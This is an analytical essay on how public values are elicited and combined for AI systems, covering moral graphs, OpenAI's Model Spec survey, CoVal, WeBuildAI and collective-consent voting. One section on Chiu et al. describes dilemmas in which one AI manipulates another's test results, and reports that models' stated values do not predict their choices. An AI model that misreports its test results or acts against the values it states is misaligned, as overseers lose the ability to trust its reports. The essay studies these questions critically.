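To find the winning values, they used PageRank, the method Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. A value scores higher if arrows lead to it from values that themselves score well. Suppose people judge curiosity wiser than discipline, and judge a third value, shared learning, wiser than curiosity. In a simplified calculation, each value starts with 1 point and passes 85% of its score along its arrow:

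- Discipline has 1 point.
- Curiosity has 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85.
- Shared learning has 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57.

Shared learning ranks first even if few people thought of it themselves, because support from everyone who judged curiosity an improvement also counts toward it. Klingefjord and colleagues want this effect because it lets the group recognize expertise without naming the experts beforehand. In their example, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common card among people who said they had had or considered an abortion. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, the card rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes.

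The method assumes that wisdom is transitive. In the example, shared learning's score depends on its being wiser than both of the other values, although nobody compared it with discipline. The researchers found only one small cycle, which they left out, and say that the assumption seems to hold for at least one step. This is weak evidence, because the 100 arrows cover fewer than 3% of the 3,570 possible pairs of the 85 values, and cycles can hardly appear among values that people did not compare.

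### Objections to the method

GPT-4's influence is a more serious problem. It wrote the cards, chose which pairs of values might form an improvement, and wrote the stories under instructions to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. An equally convincing story about a parent who moves from curiosity to discipline could test this. If a majority called that parent wiser too, the arrows would mostly reflect GPT-4's writing.

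Participants were pleased with the process. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. An appendix instead describes the second figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a different measure, since someone can think their value's position is fair and still prefer that value. The process also scored better than two Polis exercises with 300 people each. Some of this advantage may come from spending 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer, which people could enjoy regardless of what happened to their answers.

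When participants chose which values were wise to apply to their question, they picked cards written for that question 38.2% of the time and cards written for the other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations. But if a card about abortion suits a question about rioters' weapons equally well, the card may be rather vague, which is the fault they find in the public constitution.

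Members of the same team later argued in *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) that AI systems and the institutions around them need to be aligned with people's values together. A social media company reduces a user's wish for connection to "daily active users", which its investors then reduce to revenue. They argue that models of preferences cannot prevent this because someone who scrolls compulsively looks the same in the data as someone who enjoys it. Written principles leave too much open, since a model told to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, or refuse so that the student learns.

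Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which specify what counts as a value and how values relate to one another. The moral graph is one of their examples. They compare such a model to a grammar, which restricts the form of a sentence but not its content. The comparison seems too generous, because the format can also exclude beliefs. The participant in the abortion interview believed that a rule holds for everyone, and a card about what one person pays attention to cannot record that claim. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

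### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey on concrete model responses, taken by about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English.

Participants saw between 5 and 20 invented user requests on sensitive subjects. Without having read the Model Spec, they ranked and commented on four possible responses to each request. For comparison, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time, especially on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed with it mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

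The 80% figure measures people's agreement with GPT-5's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI points out that GPT-5 had already been trained on data about human preferences, so it may agree with people for reasons unrelated to the document. Having it rank the responses without the Model Spec would show how much the document contributes to the agreement. If the figure counts pairs of responses, random guessing would reach 50%.

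Researchers and a reasoning model both turned the largest disagreements into proposed changes. The researchers caught some things the model missed, such as that participants would want an assistant to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others on principle or as impractical. According to LLMBase's news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the adopted changes included the guidelines on political content.

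Reviewers weighed risks that participants, who judged one response at a time, had no reason to consider. A rule that allows persuasive political messages might seem harmless in a single conversation but enable manipulation on a large scale. Participants also judged erotica without having to consider children's safety. These are good reasons not to adopt a majority view automatically, but OpenAI then decides when the public has overlooked something. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, so the public had the least influence on the rules that override the others.

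In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI still presents collective alignment as part of how it develops the Model Spec, and says it is investing in this way of gathering public feedback. Readers cannot tell from this general commitment which rules in later versions came from the public.

### Criteria written by the crowd

The same survey also asked people what a good response should do. For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 requests in *CoVal*. Some of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion forbids religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another requires relevant Islamic context.

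One version of the dataset keeps all the criteria. To score a response, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, then add up the results for the criteria that the response meets. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average therefore contributes 5 × 2 = 10 points. Participants did not see each other's additions, so a criterion that one person added has only one rating, and if that rating is 10, the criterion also contributes 10 points.

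A shorter version keeps up to four popular criteria for each request and is supposed to leave out any that conflict, but this sometimes fails. When a parent wants to talk to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", under the short list the model should not express personal opinions and should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would endorse both criteria, but a parent with traditional beliefs would not regard the second as neutral.

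The scores predict people's choices to some extent. In a test with 982 people and new responses, participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the scores matched the group's order for about 75% of pairs. The scores would be expected to predict the group better than individuals, because people disagree about what a good response is.

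### Whether a model acts on the values it states

If the public agreed on a ranking and a developer trained a model on it, asking the model what it values would be a poor way to check the result. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang et al., 2025) compared models' stated values with their choices. It used 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy, care and freedom, drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

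To find the stated ranking, the researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two values was more important. They asked about every pair of the 16 values, in both orders and with five wordings, for a total of 16 × 15 × 5 = 1,200 questions. For the ranking by choices, they used AIRiskDilemmas, a set of 3,000 dilemmas written by another Claude model. In one, an AI system discovers that a second AI has been manipulating its test results, but reporting this would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude had labeled each action with the values that support it, so if the model reports the manipulation, that counts as a win for truthfulness over the values supporting the other action. The researchers converted the wins into Elo ratings to rank the values.

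| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated and chosen rankings | −0.12 | −0.32 |
| Rank of privacy when stated | 14 | 14 |
| Rank of privacy by choices | 1 | 1 |

The results suggest that the models' stated ranking is close to useless for predicting their choices. The negative correlations do not mean that the models choose the opposite of what they state, because with only 16 values, two unrelated rankings would typically have a correlation about 0.26 above or below zero. Yamani and colleagues also found a mismatch between stated rankings and choices with software requirements.

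The ranking based on models' choices was more consistent across contexts, such as healthcare and education, than their stated ranking was across different wordings. It also hardly changed when models had more time to reason. But models from different companies disagreed about some values. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 ranked care in their top three, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked it tenth and eleventh. In one dilemma, an AI grading a creative writing assignment notices a hidden cry for help in a student's essay. Gemini and DeepSeek reported it to a human, but GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

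Chiu and colleagues describe the choices as what models "actually" do, but the models were answering questions about imaginary situations. The value labels are another weakness. Human annotators who checked 150 dilemmas mostly agreed that the values supported the actions, but Claude did not assign the values at random, so a value can coincide with other features of an action. If privacy supports the more cautious action in 80 of 100 dilemmas, a model that always chooses the cautious action would give privacy 80 wins, even if privacy had no effect on its choices. The Moral Machine avoided this problem by varying each attribute independently, which is harder to do with values in a story.

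A single ranking may also be too simple to describe a model. Across ten models, justice ranked on average about seven places higher, and communication about six places lower, when an action affected humans than when it affected other AI systems.

No one gave these models a ranking, so the study cannot show whether they would have followed one. A direct test would instruct or train one copy of a model to rank privacy above care and a second copy to do the reverse, then give both the same dilemmas. If both copies reported the student's essay, the ranking would have made no difference to that decision.

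## Whose values should count, and with what weight

Developers who survey people about their values usually hope to act on the answers. The reasoning behind this has four steps:

1. The people a system affects should have a say in its priorities.
2. Surveys can show what those people value.
3. A fair method of combining their answers speaks for the whole group.
4. The system should therefore follow the result.

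*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered American voters in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. The pollsters worked for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

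*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) considers three reasons a developer might follow society's values. One is fairness, since people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Another is that the developer may prefer to leave ethics to others. The third is that a crowd may judge better than an individual, but Baum points out that "better" needs a standard. If the standard is the crowd's own opinion, the argument is circular, and if it is anything else, the developer has already chosen an ethical view.

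Baum argues that leaving ethics to society does not work either, because the developer must first decide who has standing, how to measure their values and how to combine them. The people surveyed cannot settle who has standing by voting, because someone must first decide who can take part in that vote. American women, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

### Who has standing

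Baum's main example is a self-driving car choosing its speed. Driving fast saves the occupants time, while driving slowly saves energy, which benefits almost everyone else. A study Baum cites found that a car's programming can change its energy efficiency per mile by 13%. If the car learns to drive from its occupants, nobody else has a say in its speed.

Developers often count the values of whoever is available. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Ghafouri et al., 2026) objects that aligning a model with people's preferences in practice means aligning it with the preferences of whichever raters the budget covered. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities that many other people did not want.

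| Candidates for standing | Reason to include them | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Users | They live with the system's output | They may gain at other people's expense |
| Other affected people | They bear costs they did not choose | They can be numerous and hard to find |
| Owners | They pay for the system and answer for it | Ownership depends on wealth |
| Experts | They can foresee consequences | Technical skill does not settle ethical questions |
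| Children | About a quarter of humanity is under 15 | The youngest cannot weigh a trade-off |
| Future people | They may vastly outnumber the living | Nobody can ask them |
| Animals | They can suffer from the decisions | Their behavior is hard to interpret |

Surveys found fairly small differences between AI practitioners and the public, so choosing between those two groups may matter less than deciding how to count people whom no survey reaches. Jakesch and colleagues argue for asking laypeople, because they see the questions as ethical rather than technical and think laypeople know things experts may not. Their argument is convincing when the question is how much a delay matters to a patient, but less convincing when the answer depends on how many diseases a less accurate program would miss.

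Including everyone's values would mean including those of murderers, who might train a car to drive dangerously. But excluding "bad" people requires defining who is bad, and Baum notes that ideas about who is mentally unfit have changed a lot over time.

Future people and animals need proxies to answer for them, and the outcome depends heavily on how much voting power those proxies get. Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years, so if every future person had a vote, their proxies would outvote everyone alive today. With no votes for future people, the living could use up resources at their expense. Baum also imagines robots that tend livestock. They might treat the animals more harshly than human workers do if they learned only from farm managers, or conclude that the herd should be freed if they gave the animals' values heavy weight.

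AI systems could one day have a claim to standing too. But anyone can copy software, so giving each copy a vote would let whoever makes the most copies win.

### Equal votes are also an ethical choice

Giving each person one vote has advantages, but it doesn't avoid these judgments, because equal votes ignore how much each person has at stake. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes the view that one vote each treats people as equals, and that majority voting lets more people live under rules they have endorsed.

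A town might have to decide how fast delivery robots may travel on its sidewalks. Fast robots would bring ninety customers their packages slightly sooner but put ten wheelchair users in danger. With equal votes, the customers win 90 to 10. If the town counts each customer's benefit as 1 point and each wheelchair user's loss as 20, the wheelchair users win 200 to 90. The second method takes the danger into account, but somebody has to choose the number 20, and people have a reason to exaggerate what they stand to lose. Equal voting also involves an ethical judgment, because it gives one person's slightly faster delivery the same weight as another person's safety.

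Whether equal weights are appropriate may also depend on what is being added up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes preferences about one's own welfare from judgments about what is best overall, including legal and moral considerations, and finds equal weights less appropriate for the overall judgments. One possible reason is that a factual mistake can undermine a person's judgment about what is best overall without reducing their interest in avoiding pain.

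### Measuring and combining the answers

The second and third steps of the argument also involve choices by the developer. Answers can change with the question format and from one week to the next. Baum cites 41 studies of how much people value the future, in which the estimated annual discount rate ranged from −6%, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes them worthless. Much of this variation seems to come from the measurement procedures.

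A single person's behavior can also conflict with their values, as when an environmentalist drives fast. A self-driving car could copy how the person drives or ask how they think they should drive. Both methods are easy to program, and either result could arguably be the person's real view. A developer who picks one method is therefore choosing between speed and the environment.

When developers combine people's answers, they also decide how to interpret disagreement. Halpern and colleagues explain that standard training from human feedback treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as errors around a shared opinion. Under that assumption, the choice of voting rule seems like a technical detail. Some values do not fit any calculation that trades one against another. If one person thinks heavy pollution is always wrong and another thinks restricting drivers is always wrong, each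 may refuse any trade-off. Giving both values finite weights makes the calculation possible but misrepresents what both people believe.

### A food charity that let people set the weights

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked people both how a system should decide and how much each group's opinion should count. They spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. When stores and other donors report surplus food, the charity chooses an organization to receive it, such as a food pantry, and volunteers deliver it.

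The charity's employees had been choosing by hand which organization received each donation, sometimes more than 100 times a day. 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations, partly because employees tended to remember the ones they had used recently. Sending food to the nearest organization saves volunteers time, but it favors wealthier areas, where donors often are. The charity did not know how to balance volunteers' time against fairness to poorer areas.

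The 24 participants came from the charity's staff, donors and volunteers, and from the organizations that receive food. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, described by travel time, local poverty and income, access to fresh food, size and past donations. A program used these choices to train a model of how much weight the person gave each factor. Participants who continued also wrote their own scoring rule, and most then answered more comparisons to retrain that model.

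Fifteen people completed every stage and chose which model should vote for them. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. One of the five chose his rule even though it matched only 76% of his answers to new comparisons, against 90% for the learned model. He thought policy should rest on principles rather than case-by-case reactions. One employee's written rule favored poor areas, but when she compared pairs she thought of daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. She chose the learned model as more practical, so the charity's algorithm gave less weight to equity than it would have if she had chosen her rule.

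For each new donation, every model ranks the available organizations, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Almost all participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. The averages of their proposals became the voting weights:

| Group | Models | Share of votes | Votes per model (of 100) | Share with equal votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 | 13% |
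| Recipient organizations | 8 | 24% | 3.0 | 35% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 | 26% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 | 26% |

An employee's model had about five times the influence of a recipient organization's and eight times that of a donor's. Participants gave employees the most weight because they run the operation and know the whole system. Nearly all participants, including the donors themselves, ranked donors last or tied for last, because donors have no further role once the food leaves their premises.

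These weights can reverse a decision. If the models of staff and donors all ranked a nearby pantry above one in a poorer area, and the other models all ranked the one in the poorer area higher, the nearby pantry would win 57 to 43. If each model had an equal vote, it would lose 39 to 61.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations:

| | Employees' choices | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
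| Inequality between organizations (Gini index) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median delivery distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index is 0 if every organization gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all. By these measures, the algorithm spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without longer drives. But this was a simulation that included only some of the constraints employees face.

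The results also do not show that the voting weights were right. Choosing organizations at random gave an even lower Gini index of 32, so it was easy to do better on this measure than employees working from memory. Running the algorithm again with equal votes, or with a formula written by the charity alone, would show what the weights contributed.

The staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned from the process that some gave recipients' needs just as much weight. Participants generally considered the algorithm fair. One volunteer agreed but trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty. An employee still makes the final choice from the algorithm's top twelve recommendations and can see how each group ranked them.

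### Voting on voting power

Averaging everyone's proposed voting weights gives each participant an equal say in setting the weights, even though the weights then make their votes unequal. Somebody could object that the staff, who know the system best, should also have more say in setting the weights. Settling that would require another vote on how much say each participant should have, and the same objection could be raised about that vote and every one after it.

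Sometimes the weights converge anyway. Suppose 3 employees think employees should have 60% of the votes, and 12 other people think employees should have 40%. Averaging all 15 answers equally gives employees 44%. If the group votes again with those weights, the employees' share rises to 0.44 × 60 + 0.56 × 40 = 48.8%. With further rounds, it converges to 50%.

But repeated voting only settles the weights among people who already have a vote or whom the voters decide to admit. At 412 Food Rescue, the people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally know nothing about how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them. Staff are a reasonable substitute on questions of logistics, but clients know best whether the food is useful to them. All but one of the participants were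 white. The researchers planned to include clients and recruit more minority participants in later work.

In practice, somebody has to end the regress by choosing a starting rule. The charity could have announced its rule, given its reasons and let the excluded groups challenge it. The charity would still have made the first choice, but people could at least see who had made it.

### From what people value to what is right

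Even if a survey included the right people and combined their answers fairly, its results would not show which values ought to come first. Jakesch and colleagues found that their respondents put safety before autonomy, but they warn against concluding from this that safety ought to come first.

The philosopher David Hume observed that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies this to AI systems that learn from human choices. Someone may favor a younger kidney patient out of fairness or out of dislike of old people, and collecting more choices does not show which motive deserves to guide the system.

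One reply is to supply the missing premise, such as "When all the options are lawful and nobody's basic rights are at stake, a public agency should do what most of the affected people prefer." Together with a survey result, this premise implies a conclusion about what the agency should do. *The Specification Trap* objects that adding an ethical assumption only moves the gap, because somebody must then justify the assumption. That is true, but every practical decision rests on some ethical assumption, so the objection is a reason to state and defend the assumption rather than to ignore surveys. This premise seems sensible for deciding how formal an agency's chatbot should be, but it could not justify hiring software that rejects members of a religion, because that would put basic rights at stake.

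Developers also need to know which kind of opinion they have measured. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that people's welfare, their judgments about overall goodness and the preferences they express in a study can all differ. A job applicant may be better off if the employer never asks about ethnicity, yet judge that the employer should ask so that it can detect discrimination. A survey that only asks "Which do you prefer?" may mix up what is better for the respondent with what the respondent judges to be better overall.

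### Prejudiced and uninformed answers

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory norms, and that a legitimate process can produce bad norms. For example, the procedure in the kidney study by Freedman and colleagues could have let race count if most participants had approved.

People can also answer without the facts they need, as the kidney survey's respondents did when they judged patients with past skin cancer. *Justice After Identity* (2026) concludes that preferences are evidence about how an AI system should behave but not the final standard, because they can be prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating.

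A system that follows public opinion also gives people a reason to manipulate that opinion. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that they could even change who makes up the society, through fertility policy or genocide. Milder manipulation is already feasible, since a chatbot can shift people's moral judgments without their noticing.

None of this shows that developers or experts would judge better. They have their own prejudices, and fewer people can vote to remove them. The better conclusion is that someone who has to give reasons for their judgments should check the survey results.

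### Deliberation, fixed limits and surveys as evidence

*From public preferences to ethical policy* (Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell, 2019) proposes using public preferences about self-driving cars only after screening them for bias, and only as far as they match major ethical theories. A related method, called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, is to seek a policy that fits public attitudes, people's behavior and competing ethical principles, adjusting each in light of the others.

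Applied to the Moral Machine, this approach would probably reject the preference for saving women, which most people abandon when they can choose equal treatment. At least one major theory, utilitarianism, strongly supports the preference for saving more lives. Ethical theories disagree more about saving the young. Public opinion could reasonably decide that question, because surveys would add nothing if they counted only where every theory already agreed.

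Somebody must still decide which theories are "major" and how much each counts. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* distinguishes moral aggregation, which combines moral theories, from social aggregation, which combines the views of different people. A developer who uses both kinds of aggregation needs to justify each one.

Members of the public can do some of the checking if they get information and time to talk. In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare referendums with collective reflective equilibrium, using the question of whether patients' responsibility for their own illness should affect their access to care. They argue that referendums often produce coarse results that miss the reasoning behind people's preferences. For example, a majority for "yes" would not show whether voters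 wanted to punish smokers or save money.

Reflection changed some answers in the food study. One volunteer had sometimes favored large organizations and sometimes small ones, but decided while writing a scoring rule that size should not matter. Baum mentions groupthink and favoritism toward one's own group as risks of group discussion, and notes that much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone. Long reflection can also lead to conclusions most people would reject, such as the philosopher David Benatar's view that having children is wrong. Deliberation therefore seems most useful for correcting factual errors and bringing out reasons, and agreement within a group does not prove that the group is right.

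Fixed limits protect minorities more directly. The German ban on weighing victims' age or gender, for example, applies regardless of what surveys find. Lee and colleagues consider limiting participants to policies that rest on principles everyone accepts, but don't say who would decide which policies qualify. This is the same regress as before, but it is less troubling here because laws and constitutions already set many such limits. People can challenge those limits in court or through elections, but they can't do the same with a threshold hidden in a company's code.

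Within those limits, surveys can serve as evidence. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that guidelines could require developers to justify going against a widely held preference. A bank whose customers put privacy before accuracy could still collect more data, but it would have to explain why. This would give the public some influence without requiring developers to follow every majority preference.

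### Collective consent

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies which options a society should accept at all, whereas most voting rules are designed to find the best one. Each person ranks the options and also says which are acceptable. The result, called collective consent, may include several options or none, and somebody chooses among the accepted ones later.

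One proposal gives three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists. To address the second, its basic rule gives each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. For a group that makes up 40% of the people, that share must be more than 60% of the whole list (100 − 40).

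In this invented example, 100 people judge four ways for an employer to get the data it needs to check its hiring software:

| Policy | 60 people | 40 people | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants must state their ethnicity to the employer | 1st, acceptable | 4th, unacceptable | 60% |
| Applicants may state it to an independent center | 2nd, acceptable | 2nd, acceptable | 100% |
| The employer collects nothing | 3rd, unacceptable | 1st, acceptable | 40% |
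| The employer guesses from names | 4th, unacceptable | 3rd, unacceptable | 0% |

If people vote for their favorite, mandatory disclosure wins with 60% of the vote. Under collective consent, the other 40% can block it because they prefer all three other policies, which make up 75% of the list. The last two policies lack majority support, so only the independent center remains.

If the independent center were not on the list, no policy would pass. The minority could still block mandatory disclosure because they prefer two of the three remaining policies (67%) to it. An election would still declare a winner, but here the employer would have to propose a better policy. If everyone accepted two policies, both would pass.

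Dong and colleagues tested such rules on five datasets, including OpenAI's CoVal, a kidney survey and the Moral Machine. In 50 of 319 CoVal cases and 37 of 60 simulated kidney cases, a rule that accepted every option with majority support let through at least one that a minority could have blocked. The proportional veto alone accepted options with less than half the public's support in 52 CoVal cases and all 60 kidney cases. They therefore favor a version of the veto that compares the size of the objecting group with the number of people who accept the option. This guarantees majority support and still gives minorities a veto.

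CoVal participants could mark responses as unacceptable, but the kidney respondents only chose between patients, so the researchers assumed that a respondent accepts any patient whose estimated score is above zero. The kidney results therefore show how the rules behave, not which patients the public would accept.

The veto also depends on which options are listed, so whoever writes the list can weaken the protection without changing anyone's vote. In the version of the example without the independent center, the employer could add a policy of publishing every applicant's ethnicity, which the minority would like even less than mandatory disclosure. The minority would then prefer only two of the four policies (50%) to mandatory disclosure and would lose its veto under the basic rule. Under the researchers' preferred version of the rule, the employer would need to add three such policies.

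Dong and colleagues see their method as a complement to deliberation, useful when people still disagree after discussing the options. The method cannot replace fixed limits, because a proportional veto gives small groups little power. With ten policies on the list, a group of 5% could block a policy only if it preferred more than 95% of the list to that policy, but it can prefer at most nine of the ten, or 90%. If the policy excluded the group's members from jobs because of their religion, only a rule that no vote can override would protect them.
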